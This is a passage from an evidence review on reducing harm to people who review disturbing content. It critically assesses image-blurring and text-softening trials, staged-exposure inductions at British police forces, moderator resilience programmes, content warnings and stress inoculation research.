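Still, the hover group comes closest to what the test requires, because its members reported less exhaustion, could see whatever they needed and labelled the images just as well. But the images were easy to label because the researchers had removed the borderline cases. They also had workers judge for themselves what should appear on Facebook, whereas professionals have to apply the platform's rules.

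### Two weeks at Google

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's 2019 greyscale trial used working moderators and their real queues. Seventy-six moderators reviewed ordinary images for two weeks, then greyscale ones for another two. In a parallel trial, 37 did the same with blurred images. According to Lewitzka and colleagues' summary, positive mood rose with greyscale and fell with blur, and negative mood did not change in either trial. Moderators found the blur frustrating, although Das and colleagues say moderators could lift it by hovering over the image.

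Mood changed in these trials, but the larger Flinders experiment did not reproduce the change. All the Google participants had seen the unmodified images first, so they knew what had changed and could guess why, whereas people in the first Flinders study saw only one format. Expecting to feel better may alone have raised the Google participants' mood scores. It is equally possible that there is a benefit that appears over two weeks of real work but not in half an hour with 32 images.

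Later summaries of the Google trials differ on whether blur made decisions worse. Das and colleagues say their own finding that fixed blur lowered accuracy is consistent with the trials, whereas Park and colleagues say that neither greyscale nor blur compromised performance in them. Neither group reports that greyscale made decisions worse.

### Rewriting hate speech

Park and colleagues softened text instead of pictures. Eighty Korean speakers, 11 of whom had some moderation experience, reviewed 100 comments for an invented news platform. Half were labelled hateful in an existing dataset, and the researchers had checked those labels. Participants rated how hateful each comment was and decided whether to delete it.

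The experiment had four groups of 20 participants. The control group saw the original comments. For the second group, a grey bar hid the target of the comment, such as "women". For the third, a language model had replaced offensive phrases with milder ones, such as "embarrassing moment" for "downfall". The fourth group saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

All three softened versions lowered the severity ratings of the hateful comments, but mood and fatigue worsened in every group and did not differ significantly between groups. Even so, 75% of the third group felt that the milder wording had protected them. People who read milder wording took about 25 or 26 minutes, compared with 18 for the others, and the extra time may have offset part of any benefit.

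The decisions did not follow the severity ratings. Park and colleagues report each group's accuracy and recall (the hit rate, H). Because exactly half of the comments were hateful, one can use these figures to calculate the share of normal comments each group deleted, and then the criterion c. The last two columns of the table give these results, which are approximate because they are calculated from rounded group averages.

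| What the group saw | Severity rating of hateful comments (1 to 5) | Hateful comments deleted | Normal comments deleted | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 3.94 | 62% | 4% | 0.72 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 54% | 4% | 0.83 |
| Milder wording | 3.66 | 67% | 7% | 0.52 |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 71% | 13% | 0.29 |

If people are more willing to let through comments that seem milder, c should be higher in all three softened groups than in the control group, but it is higher in only one. The group that could reveal the originals gave lower severity ratings than the control group, yet deleted more of both the hateful and the normal comments. I would not draw strong conclusions from this pattern, because neither accuracy nor recall differed significantly between groups, and individuals in the control group deleted anywhere from 5% to 98% of the hateful comments.

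Interviews suggest why milder wording need not make people lenient. Many participants could guess what the original had said, and one explained that she often deleted comments after "imagining the worst-case scenario". But when some participants in the second and third groups reviewed their decisions, they wanted to delete comments they had kept, often because the softening had concealed a slur.

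The experiment therefore meets neither requirement of the indirect test. Participants' general mood was no better than the control group's, so it is doubtful that they felt less, and the comments they saw lacked words that mattered. Their lower severity ratings are not evidence of desensitisation, because those comments were milder. At most, the results suggest that severity ratings and decisions to delete do not always change together, so one may be a poor substitute for the other.

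Exposure might also affect judgement by leading evaluators to share the views they review, which could happen even if their feelings did not weaken. One participant in the control group, after reading a run of hostile comments about some baseball players, began to wonder whether the players had done something wrong after all. Some participants who read softened comments said the changes helped them keep their distance from such opinions. Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

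### The people whom the analysis left out

The Flinders image study provides little evidence on whether softening images changes decisions, because scores were so near the maximum that they left almost no room for a difference. Lewitzka and colleagues counted how many of 14 clearly violating images each person flagged. In the first study, the averages were 13.56 for unmodified images, 13.45 for blurred ones and 13.43 for greyscale ones, and in the second they were just as close. The researchers rightly present this as an exploratory check.

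The researchers had also excluded many of the people who could have shown a change in judgement. In the first study they excluded 40 of 369 volunteers for misjudging any of the eight neutral or ominous images that broke no rule, and another 15 for getting more than three of the 14 clear violations wrong. This was a sensible way to remove people who click at random, and it suited a study of mood, but not everyone who makes these errors is necessarily careless. A volunteer who flags the soldier on the stretcher may have become quicker to see harm, and one who passes four clear violations may have a high threshold for it.

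After these exclusions, everyone left in the first study had a false alarm rate of zero on the harmless images and a hit rate of at least 11 in 14 on the clear violations, so neither d′ nor c could vary much. If blurring had made some participants much more lenient or much more suspicious, these exclusions would have removed them. The second study was less strict and excluded only 13 people for their answers, but its accuracy score still covered only clear violations.

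The ten debatable images would be more informative. The researchers' data are public, so someone could compare how often each group flagged these images, such as the one of the knife at the neck. That comparison would probably still understate any effect, because Lewitzka and colleagues chose images that pilot participants had judged as similarly as possible across formats.

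## Training that prepares reviewers by staged exposure or resilience exercises

The simulations tried to protect people by changing the images or how people looked at them, but employers can also try to prepare the reviewers themselves. Some British police forces show new staff a few images under supervision before they start the work. Some moderation companies teach coping skills, such as ways to calm the body, and may never show a disturbing image in class. People call both "resilience training", but only the first is exposure training, which means planned and usually graded contact with distressing material, so evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does.

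### Why graded exposure might reduce anxiety

Staged exposure comes from the treatment of phobias. A patient who is afraid of dogs might start with a photograph, then watch a small dog from across the street, and only weeks later stroke one. Psychologists have two main explanations for why this helps.

The older explanation is habituation. Within a session, anxiety rises when the patient first meets the dog, then falls if she stays. From one session to the next, it starts or peaks lower. Once a step has become dull, the next one looks less daunting. According to emotional processing theory, which Foa and Kozak set out in 1986, the fear must also be active before a person can learn anything that corrects it, so an exercise that causes no distress may achieve nothing.

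The rival explanation is inhibitory learning, which the psychologist Michelle Craske and her colleagues have done most to develop. On this view, when a patient expects a dog to bite and it doesn't, she forms a new memory that competes with the old fear but never erases it. Her learning depends on how wrong her prediction was, and she need not be calm by the end of the session. The old fear can return in a new place or after a long gap, which is a reason to practise with many dogs in many places.

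The two explanations suggest different ways to introduce a new analyst to harmful images. If exposure works through habituation, she should view mild images until they stop upsetting her and then move to more severe ones. If it works through inhibitory learning, she should first say what she fears will happen (perhaps that she will have to run out of the room) and then view the images to find out whether it does. In that case, a varied set of images might serve her better than a strict progression from mild to severe.

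Neither explanation fits reviewing as well as it fits a fear of dogs. A phobic patient's prediction is usually false, but a reviewer who fears that an image will come back to her at night may be right, since most of the police staff described earlier had intrusions. A training session followed by a week of intrusions would confirm her fear. Much of what reviewers feel also isn't fear. An analyst may be sad or angry because someone abused the child in the picture, and exposure cannot teach her that the abuse didn't happen.

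### A comparison from the treatment of PTSD

*Graduated exposure to traumatic events decreases distress during prolonged exposure therapy* (Buccellato, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared graduated and standard versions of the therapy in American service members and veterans with PTSD. In prolonged exposure therapy, patients repeatedly recount a traumatic memory aloud in detail. The standard version starts with the worst memory. In the graduated version, patients picked their three worst memories and began with the third worst. They repeated it until it no longer caused strong distress, then moved on to the second worst and finally the worst. Both groups had 15 sessions of 90 minutes over three weeks.

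Patients rated their distress from 0 (complete calm) to 100 (the worst anxiety they had ever felt). For the worst memory, the average peak rating was 88 in the standard group and 75 in the graduated group. The graduated group's peaks for their other two memories were 72 and 75, so the worst memory, when they reached it, upset them about as much as the third worst had. This is consistent with practice on the easier memories carrying over to the worst one.

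The trial is not strong evidence that staging the memories reduced distress. It assigned patients to treatment packages at random, but by Buccellato and colleagues' count the packages differed in eight ways, only two of which were the order and number of memories. The graduated group also had a spouse or friend at one session, did its homework in the clinic, and talked to staff after each exercise. The analysis left out 13 graduated patients who had attended too few sessions or had not worked through all three memories, compared with one patient in the standard group. If those 13 were among the most distressed, leaving them out made the graduated group's average distress look too low. Patients in the standard group also spent all their exposure sessions on a single memory, which gave them more chances to record a very high peak for it.

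Lower distress did not lead to more recoveries. In the trial as a whole, 48% of the graduated group and 61% of the standard group no longer had a PTSD diagnosis at the end of treatment, and about half of each group had no diagnosis six months later. The groups also did not differ in how many people completed treatment. At best, grading seems to have made exposure easier to bear.

Preparing a reviewer is harder than treating one of these patients. A patient works on a few past events, retelling the same memory each time, and treatment eventually ends. A reviewer keeps seeing new videos for as long as she does the job, so her training has to transfer to unseen material. The trial could show, at most, transfer from one of a patient's own memories to another. The patient is also already ill and stands to gain from an unpleasant exercise, whereas a new analyst is usually well, and a training image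 could leave her with an unwanted memory.

### How two British police forces do it

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes a practice that Nottinghamshire Police began in March 2023 (*Internet child exploitation*, 2024). New members of the force's child exploitation team first talk through the legal categories of indecent images with experienced colleagues. They then look at real cases in Griffeye, the software officers use for grading, starting with category C, the least serious, then B, then A. After each stage they have time to reflect and talk to supervisors. They see worse material only when they feel able to, and anyone who feels unsuited to the role can say so.

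This is the clearest example of exposure training for reviewers, but the steps may be less even than they look because the legal categories do not track how upsetting an image is. A category A photograph could be easier to look at than a category C video of a sobbing child. An induction ordered by emotional difficulty would need its own ranking, perhaps a different one for each recruit.

The force recorded a sickness rate "well below force average", favourable comments from staff, and better recruitment and retention, but gave no figures. The force average is a poor comparison because it includes officers who get hurt on patrol. The same team's sickness rate before March 2023 would be a better one. The team also has psychological support every six months, welfare days, debriefs and breaks from viewing. The force found it hard to measure the overall effect because staged exposure is only one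 part of this support. Nobody has formally evaluated the practice, and the College of Policing lists it as "untested", although another College copy of the entry has "Promising" under "Does it work?". The second label probably reflects the opinion of the police inspectorate, which called the practice promising after an inspection.

Leicestershire Police has used a shorter procedure since January 2024. According to the College of Policing's *Pre-deployment process for online child sexual abuse and indecent images of children* (2025), it runs as follows:

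1. An officer or staff member asks to join the department that investigates online child abuse, and managers agree to the move in principle.
2. An officer trained in image grading shows the candidate a small selection of images from across the legal categories.
3. The candidate answers a written questionnaire about feelings, reservations, support needs and willingness to go on to the grading course. Nobody scores it, but the trainer refers any worries to the head of department.
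4. A candidate who does not feel able to do the work stays put, and the force finds someone else.
5. The candidate can also spend time with the department, seeing warrants, interviews and the handling of devices.

Since the process began, "multiple people" have decided not to join after the viewing, and the force has not had to move anyone out of the department because of trauma from the images. The College lists this practice as untested too.

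Leicestershire's procedure looks more like screening than training. Suppose that 20 people apply and four of them would find the work unbearable. If all four realise this during the viewing and withdraw, nobody has to leave later, but the other 16 are no more resilient than before. The four would still benefit by avoiding a job that would have hurt them, and the force set up the process partly to avoid the cost of moving people twice. Their withdrawal would not show that exposure reduces anxiety. Nobody knows how well a short viewing predicts how someone will cope with a year of the work. Some who withdrew might have coped after a few weeks, and some who stayed may be struggling without having asked to leave.

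Nottinghamshire's staged process can also screen people out, because recruits can stop at any stage. Its sickness rate might therefore be low because of who stays on the team, whether or not the stages help them.

Professional bodies still recommend introducing reviewers to harmful content gradually, although their agreement does not show whether this works. INHOPE's *Developing Resilience in the Digital Safety field recap (part 1)*, from the association of hotlines that take reports of illegal content, suggests guided exposure at the interview stage and a slow increase in the level of content after hiring. According to Forensic Focus' *Protecting The Protectors*, the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children has a framework for employers that encourages a gradual and closely supervised start. A slow start is a sensible precaution because recruits will see the material anyway,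 and it at least gives them a chance to leave.

### Programmes that teach coping

The most thoroughly documented programme for moderators is the TaskUs Method, run by the outsourcing company TaskUs. The first version combined lessons from positive psychology with group activities on managing emotions. In a 2022 evaluation, conducted during the pandemic, Steiger and colleagues followed moderators from their second week in the job to their third month. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, report that burn-out and secondary traumatic stress did not get worse over that time, and that more resilient moderators had less of both.

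Savio and colleagues themselves evaluated the second version, over a longer period. All six worked for TaskUs, and two had also worked on the first evaluation. Licensed professionals and coaches ran sessions during paid working hours, and 80 to 90% of staff attended. Moderators used role play, games and discussion to explore a monthly theme, such as music, movement, inner speech or "nervous system regulation". Savio and colleagues call the programme "stress-inoculating", but they describe no session in which moderators practise these skills while looking at disturbing material.

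The study had no control group. It included 311 moderators, almost all in Southeast Asia and India, who answered surveys in their first three months and again after 5 to 10 months. Only 131 answered a third survey, after 11 to 16 months. The table shows average scores on two scales from 10 to 50, first for everyone with data at each survey and then for the 131 who answered all three.

| Time in the job | Secondary stress, everyone | Secondary stress, same 131 people | Burn-out, everyone | Burn-out, same 131 people |
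|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 months | 21.10 | 20.19 | 17.50 | 16.85 |
| 5–10 months | 21.50 | 20.44 | 18.65 | 17.66 |
| 11–16 months | 21.16 | 21.16 | 18.02 | 18.02 |

Between the second and third surveys, average scores for secondary stress and burn-out fell across all respondents but rose slightly among the people who answered all three. The apparent improvement comes from the absence of 180 people who answered the second survey but not the third. The published averages imply that at the second survey these 180 scored about 22.3 for secondary stress and 19.4 for burn-out, against 20.4 and 17.7 for the others. Savio and colleagues do not know why they are missing. Some may have joined too late to reach a third survey, which would be harmless, but others may have left or stopped answering. They suggest that the dropout may be random, but the higher scores of those who dropped out give some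 reason to doubt it.

Among the 131, secondary stress rose by about one point from the first survey to the last, but the rise was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported test, runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7. A large average worsening is therefore unlikely among people who stayed and answered, but a modest one is possible. Burn-out rose by 1.2 points, resilience fell by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 40, and moderators' satisfaction from helping others fell by 1.6 points. These three changes were small but statistically significant.

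Savio and colleagues describe the stable stress scores as evidence of a protective effect, because earlier research had found that moderators get worse over time. That comparison is shaky because the 2024 survey by Spence and colleagues found no link between time in the job and either distress or secondary trauma. Stable scores may therefore be normal for moderators, with or without training. TaskUs also screens applicants with a psychological test, partly to avoid hiring people who are likely to develop secondary traumatic stress, which may help explain the low scores.

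Another problem is that the study has no measurement from before the 131 saw any harmful content. They had been in the job for an average of 2.3 months at the first survey and 13.6 at the last, so although the surveys spanned 18 months, the study followed them for about 11 months on average. TaskUs' *Moderator Well-being* claims that the company's moderators report "meaningful habituation" within four weeks of starting. If that is right, most of the change had already happened when the study began.

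The paper states that it cannot establish cause without a control group. TaskUs, however, presents the results on its website as "proving" that programmes of this kind work.

*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found serious gaps in the validity of self-report scales in regions where content review is common. Unchanged scores on a questionnaire are less reassuring if nobody has checked that it is valid for the people answering it.

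### Untrained comparisons and a small pilot

*Building a Resilient Workforce* (Steiger, 2020), an earlier doctoral dissertation, did include people without training for comparison. It analysed existing records from a resilience programme at an American company, with 497 employees in one data set and 361 in the other. Whether the company had offered employees the training helped to predict their resilience scores, as did their age, but all the effects were small. When the company made weekly attendance compulsory, neither resilience nor professional quality of life changed significantly. This gives little reason to think that more sessions would help, although a benefit remains possible because the keenest employees may already have been attending.

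A Spanish pilot (NCT06383715) tried a cognitive-behavioural workshop, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts and to change what they do in response. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Congitive Behavioral Therapy Workshop for Content Moderators* lists 12 participants, no control group, and the Universidad Europea de Valencia as sponsor. Participants had to have worked as moderators for at least six months, so the workshop was not preparation for the job.

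A clinical psychologist led four weekly group sessions of 90 minutes. According to Syfrah (2024), another site that copies registry entries, the first session covered the effects of exposure to other people's trauma, and the second covered the link between thoughts and feelings. The third covered emotions, with exposure therapy as one topic, and the fourth covered social support, work habits and sleep. The entry does not indicate that participants viewed disturbing material during the sessions. The researchers planned to measure general distress, PTSD symptoms, job satisfaction and coping at the start and after 4 and 12 weeks. The study ended in August 2024, and its results do not appear to be public. Even very good results from 12 people without a control group would mainly show that moderators are willing to attend such a workshop, which was part of its purpose.

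Research from outside the companies is less favourable. The survey study *Content moderator coping strategies* found no link between wellbeing services and lower distress or trauma, although moderators who sought support from colleagues had lower levels of both. The survey could have missed a benefit if the most distressed moderators were also the most likely to use the services. In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, most of whom had worked on Meta or TikTok content, and interviewed 15 of them. The interviewees considered corporate wellness programmes ineffective and inadequate. They also described poor pay, toxic workplaces and expired work permits, problems that breathing exercises are unlikely to help much with.

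The African sample has its own bias, because the researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, where people with grievances may be more common. But they reached people whom company studies usually miss. Former moderators were significantly more distressed than current ones, perhaps because the harm lasts or because the worst affected had left. In either case, a study of only current moderators would make any training they had received look more effective than it was.

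### Why a warning is not enough

The simplest preparation is to warn people about what they will see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis in which Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined 12 studies of content warnings. In nine studies that measured emotional reactions, people who had read a warning were just as distressed by the material as people who had not. In five studies, warnings made people more anxious beforehand. Warnings did not lead people to avoid the material (five studies) or affect how well they understood a text (three studies).

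Bridgland's explanation is that a warning tells people they may feel bad without telling them what to do about it. She suggests, as a proposal for further research, that training in managing emotions might help people use the warning. The participants were not professional reviewers, who know that their queue contains disturbing items and usually cannot skip them.

The Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance for exposure to sensitive content* lists a lack of forewarning among the features of a workplace that can make the strain worse. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, which suggests that warnings do not make the images less distressing, since warnings can still help workers in other ways. An applicant who knows what the job involves can turn it down, and an analyst who knows that a bad case is coming can put it off until a colleague is in the office. The meta-analysis therefore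 gives no reason to withhold warnings from recruits.

### The missing trial of staged exposure

Brief searches of the web and PubMed, a database of medical research, found no randomised trial of staged exposure for people who review harmful material, but may have missed one. The two police forces did not publish anxiety scores from before and after their viewings, and the TaskUs studies evaluated a different kind of training. The claim that staged exposure makes reviewers less anxious is therefore based on an analogy with therapy and on favourable comments from staff. Neither force has published results showing whether new staff grade images more accurately, more leniently or more harshly after a staged introduction.

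Savio and colleagues argue that a control group would be unethical because it would withhold a safety measure from people at risk. This is true only if the programme works, which a trial would test. Researchers can also put the control group on a waiting list and give them the same training later. *A Group Intervention to Promote Resilience in Nursing Professionals* describes a trial that randomly assigned nurses to an eight-week course or a waiting list and followed them for nine months. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A comprehensive group intervention for psychosocial personnel at risk of stress* lists another trial, in which people on the waiting list keep their usual support. Most of the studies in *The Efficacy of Resiliency Training Programs*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, used a waiting list. Savio and colleagues suggest comparing different programmes and call for a randomised trial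 across several companies.

Staged exposure should be easier to test than a wellness programme, because every recruit will see the material anyway. An employer could randomly assign half of its recruits to a staged start and half to its usual induction, with the same counselling and right to withdraw for both groups. Researchers would need to measure anxiety before the first image, and again when recruits met a kind of material the training had not covered. They would also have to count withdrawals in both groups and follow up with those who left. Otherwise, the training could again appear to build resilience when it had only screened out the less resilient recruits. If both groups also labelled the same set of anchor items, including borderline ones, the trial would show whether the training had changed their judgements as well as their feelings.

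## Whether training under simulated stress carries over to real work

No trial has yet tested whether training under simulated stress carries over to reviewers' real work, so the evidence comes from other groups, mainly pilots, police officers and therapists. Much of it concerns stress inoculation training, which teaches ways of coping and then has trainees use them under simulated stress.

### Three kinds of transfer

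A training effect can carry over to new items, to a new stressor or task, or to the job itself, and each kind of transfer needs its own test.

| What the effect carries over to | Example | What researchers would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| New items of the same type | An analyst who trained on 50 photographs of injuries is less upset by similar photographs she has never seen | Distress and labels on items kept out of the training |
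| A different stressor or task | She also copes better with audio recordings, or with a quota that leaves her ten seconds per item | Distress and labels after a change in the stressor or the task, preferably one at a time |
| The job | She copes better with her real queue | Distress, intrusions and audited decisions over months of work, including among people who leave |

All three tests need an untrained comparison group, because people often get calmer and more skilled with practice alone. Success in one test does not guarantee success in another. An analyst might stay calm over unfamiliar photographs in a quiet training room and still struggle on a night shift with a quota. A test on the last day of a course can't show whether the effect lasts until the end of the month.

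### How stress inoculation training works

The psychologists Meichenbaum and Cameron developed stress inoculation training in the early 1970s to treat phobias, and others later used it for exam nerves, public speaking and stress at work. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, describe three phases:

1. Trainees learn what stress is and how it is likely to affect them.
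2. They learn and rehearse coping skills, such as relaxing their muscles, replacing unhelpful thoughts or solving problems step by step.
3. They apply these skills in conditions that come gradually closer to the real situation, often through role play or by imagining it.

Of the programmes for reviewers described earlier, TaskUs's resembles the second phase and Nottinghamshire's staged introduction the third.

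Driskell and Johnston, in *Stress Exposure Training*, adapted the method for people who must perform well under pressure, such as naval crews tracking aircraft. They insist the training must fit the job. A crew that has to make decisions amid noise and time pressure should practise doing so, and that training may be of little use to a paramedic.

Their first phase also gives trainees more information than a content warning does. Trainees learn how they are likely to feel, what will happen and what they can do about it. Driskell and Johnston describe an experiment in which people who received all this information before a stressful computer-based decision task were less anxious and made fewer errors than people who received only general instructions. This result is consistent with Bridgland's explanation of why content warnings fail, although the two kinds of study used very different tasks.

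### Anxiety falls more than performance improves

A meta-analysis by Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies, published between 1977 and 1991, that compared stress inoculation training with a control group. The studies had 1,837 participants in total. The meta-analysis reports effects as correlations (r) between receiving the training and doing better on a measure, where 0 means no benefit. The correlation was 0.51 for anxiety about a specific task, such as an exam or a speech, 0.37 for general anxiety at the time of measurement, and 0.30 for performance. If the trained and untrained groups were of equal size, these correlations correspond to differences of about 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 standard deviations.

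The effects also depended on how trainees had practised.

| Outcome | All studies | Practice by imagining the situation | Practice by acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about the specific task | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| General anxiety at the time | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Performance | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Anxiety about the task fell more in studies where trainees imagined practising it, but performance improved more in studies where they acted it out. An employer who chose a course because it made trainees less nervous could therefore pick the one that helped their work less. However, the studies may also have differed in their trainees or tasks.

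More sessions were associated with larger reductions in anxiety but not with better performance. Saunders and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the courses aimed to reduce anxiety, which may not be enough to improve performance. Driskell and Mullen (1995) summarised several meta-analyses for the US Army in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*. They similarly found that relaxation training reduces anxiety, but they had too little data to determine its effect on performance.

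These averages probably overstate the benefit a reviewer could expect. The effect on general anxiety was 0.41 when the control group had no contact with the researchers, but 0.29 when it spent the same amount of time on another activity, so part of the benefit seems to come from taking part in any activity. Many studies also selected unusually anxious people. Among people with normal anxiety, the effects were 0.27 for general anxiety and 0.24 for performance, although anxiety about the specific task fell more in this group than among anxious people.

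In their meta-analysis, Saunders and colleagues found 40 tests of the training's effect on general anxiety but only 11 of its effect on performance, and just one of those 11 took place outside a laboratory. Too few studies had trainees practise under gradually increasing stress for the researchers to tell whether that helps. The gradual increase is the part of the method that most resembles staged exposure, so the meta-analysis cannot be used as evidence for staged exposure.

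### New stressors and new tasks

Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, tested whether the benefits of stress training transfer to a different stressor or a different task. Participants performed a laboratory task under stress, received training designed for that task and stressor, and then performed the task under stress again. They then faced a new stressor or a new task. The researchers measured performance and self-reported stress, and report that the benefits of the training persisted in the new conditions.

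This is encouraging for reviewers, since no course can cover everything that will appear in a queue. But two laboratory tasks can be much more alike than a training exercise and a year of moderation, even if both tasks are new to the participant. James Driskell also co-wrote the meta-analysis and helped develop the training model, so it is important that other researchers test it independently.

*Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight* (McClernon, McCauley and colleagues, 2011) reports one such test that took people out of the laboratory. The study randomly assigned 30 people who had never flown to two groups of 15. Both groups learned to make turns in a flight simulator. The stress-trained group then put one foot in ice water for five minutes while an experimenter told them to breathe normally, concentrate on the task, ignore the distraction and pay close attention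 to their flying targets. They practised in the simulator for another ten minutes with the foot still in the water. The control group practised flying for the same amount of time without the water or the coping advice.

After a break of about ten minutes, all 30 flew a real light aircraft for 15 minutes on instruments alone, with an instructor beside them. The stress-trained group flew more smoothly, according to the aircraft's recordings. The instructors, who did not know who had been in which group, also rated that group's flying higher. Each difference between the groups accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores that other factors in the analysis did not explain, but with only 15 people per group, the true effects could be much smaller.

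The trained group did not report significantly less stress during the flight. In an earlier experiment by McClernon, where people had a foot in ice water during both the training and the test, the trained group reported less stress and also performed better. McClernon and colleagues suggest that people get used to a stressor when it stays the same, but that only their coping skills carry over when it changes. That would fit the experience of the police staff who had become numb to familiar images but were still shaken by new ones. If the same is true of reviewers, training might help them work well with a new kind of disturbing content but not make it less distressing to see.

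The trained group received both the water and the advice, so the experiment cannot show which made the difference. The flight also came soon after the training, so nobody knows how long the benefit would have lasted.

### Police training tested with a staged incident

Arnetz and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2009 with a much longer gap between training and testing. Police officers attended ten weekly two-hour sessions of relaxation and imagery rehearsal (practising in their imagination). Twelve months later, the researchers tested them in a live simulation of a critical incident.

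The long delay is a strength of this design, because a benefit that lasted a year would be more than a brief lift after a course. But the outcome was measured in a staged emergency, where officers know that nobody is going to die. Even a large benefit would show only that imagined practice carries over to a simulation, and it might not carry over to a real emergency. Behaviour on patrol would be a better measure, though real incidents differ so much that it would be hard to compare officers fairly.

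Antony, Brar and colleagues (2020) cover this trial in *Interventions for the prevention and management of occupational stress injury*, an overview of reviews about police, firefighters and prison officers. They identified 47 relevant studies, 24 on prevention, and concluded that prevention programmes, including resilience training, had positive outcomes. Support for that conclusion is weak, because only 19 of the 47 studies were randomised trials, they did not assess the quality of individual studies, and they rated 10 of the 14 reviews they drew on as "critically low" in quality.

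The overview mainly covered mental health rather than job performance, so it provides little evidence about decisions. Its search included coroners and forensic pathologists, who examine disturbing evidence and reach conclusions about it, but found no studies of them. Their work is closer to reviewing harmful content than an armed confrontation is. Some police officers review abuse images, but a trial of emergency training is not evidence about that part of police work.

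### Therapists practising on a virtual patient

Simulation can also target what professionals believe about distressing work. Many therapists avoid exposure therapy, the treatment for phobias described earlier, because they fear that it will harm patients or be more than they can bear. In *Enhancing Therapist Training in the Delivery of Exposure Therapy*, Kemp, Rosen and colleagues (2026) treated these fears much as therapists treat phobias, by having the therapists face the situation they dreaded.

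Forty-one clinicians attended a four-hour online workshop, then each spent two hours with a virtual patient whose exercises ranged from looking at a shoe to touching it to the face. Every 45 seconds, the clinician decided whether to make the exercise harder, make it easier or leave it unchanged. The researchers randomly assigned 20 clinicians to use a virtual-reality headset and 21 to use a laptop.

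On a 0-to-84 scale of negative beliefs, the headset group's average fell from 30.9 to 21.2 after the workshop and then to 16.7 after the simulation. The laptop group's average fell from 28.8 to 21.2 and then to 16.3. Both averages were slightly lower a month later, and the headset had no detectable advantage over the laptop.

Every clinician in the trial used a simulation, so the trial did not test whether simulation works better than no simulation. More than half of the improvement came before anyone met the virtual patient, and the later improvement might partly reflect extra time with the trainers or answering the same questions again. In the laptop group, the change from just before to just after the simulation was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

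At the one-month follow-up, Kemp and colleagues measured only the clinicians' knowledge, confidence and beliefs. They did not measure whether the clinicians later used exposure therapy with patients, or how well they did it. They cite earlier research in which confidence predicted how often therapists said they used the treatment. That link makes a change in practice plausible but does not demonstrate one.

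The program also lowered the virtual patient's distress by about one point every two minutes for as long as the exposure continued, so therapists learned that patients calm down by treating one that was designed to. This is a reasonable lesson if most real patients do the same, and Kemp and colleagues say that serious harm from exposure therapy is very rare. The same approach would be riskier with reviewers, because a simulated shift after which everyone recovers within minutes could wrongly persuade recruits that the work is safe.

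### How much of this applies to reviewers

Coping skills that direct attention away from the source of stress and towards the task are likely to transfer poorly to reviewing harmful content, because the source of stress is the material the reviewer has to judge. A pilot with a foot in ice water can ignore the foot and concentrate on flying. If a reviewer learned to look away from distressing details in a video of a beating, she might feel better but miss the evidence she needed. These skills might still help with pressures separate from the material, such as noise, a strict quota or the fear of failing an audit.

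Stress inoculation training also mostly prepares people for an event that ends, such as an exam, a flight or an operation. Reviewers may make thousands of decisions in a shift and come back the next day, and some of the worst effects appear at home. The meta-analysis covered anxiety and performance but not intrusions, and the flight experiment lasted one day. Neither shows that training prevents harm from building up over months, or that it desensitises anyone to a whole class of material.

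These studies also don't show how training would affect judgements of harm. A smoother flight is usually a better one, but a reviewer who flags fewer items may be more accurate or merely more lenient. For instance, a coping course that made a nervous recruit less afraid of mistakes might raise her criterion for flagging without improving her discrimination.

Military training often relies on overlearning, or practising something well past the point of getting it right. Driskell and Johnston describe soldiers who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun and made 65% fewer errors than a control group eight weeks later. They also warn that people who overlearn a response may keep giving it after it has become wrong. Unlike the steps for reassembling a machine gun, moderation policies keep changing. Drilling recruits on obvious violations might make them quick with those items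 and rigid with borderline ones. Driskell and Mullen add that the benefit of overlearning for memory disappears after about five or six weeks, although it fades less for physical tasks. Reviewers would therefore need regular refreshers.

The case for realistic practice is stronger. Driskell and Johnston cite an experiment in which ordinary training improved people's decisions in normal conditions but not under time pressure. Moderators often have only seconds per item, so a recruit who has only discussed examples at leisure may not be ready for the job. This finding and the larger performance gains from acting a task out suggest that recruits should practise making the actual decisions, slowly at first and then at the pace of the job. They could learn to apply complicated rules quickly on spam or misleading advertisements, and trainers could introduce disturbing material later.

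## Whether weaker feelings make harm seem less serious

Practising on spam first would let recruits learn the rules before disturbing material had a chance to dull their feelings. That precaution matters for their decisions only if dulled feelings change what people call harmful. The usual argument that they do has four steps:

1. People use their feelings as evidence of how bad something is.
2. Repeated exposure weakens those feelings.
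3. Familiar kinds of harm therefore seem less serious, and severity ratings fall.
4. Written rules do not prevent this, so evaluators let through material they should stop.

The third step follows from the first two only if people base their judgements on the feelings that weaken. The fourth step needs separate evidence, because most researchers in this area asked ordinary people for their opinions, whereas an evaluator has to apply someone else's rules.

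### How far people judge by feeling

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) cite seven experiments in which changing people's emotions seemed to change how acceptable they found an act. To find out which emotions matter, they separate distress at an outcome, such as a person in pain, from aversion to an action, such as stabbing someone, which can feel wrong even when an actor does it with a stage knife. People's condemnation of harmful acts was more closely related to their aversion to the action than to their distress at the suffering.

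A moderator may get used to the sight of wounds and still recoil from the act of cutting someone. If she judges mostly by her reaction to the act, getting used to the wounds might change her ratings very little. Nobody seems to have checked which of these reactions fades in people who review such material.

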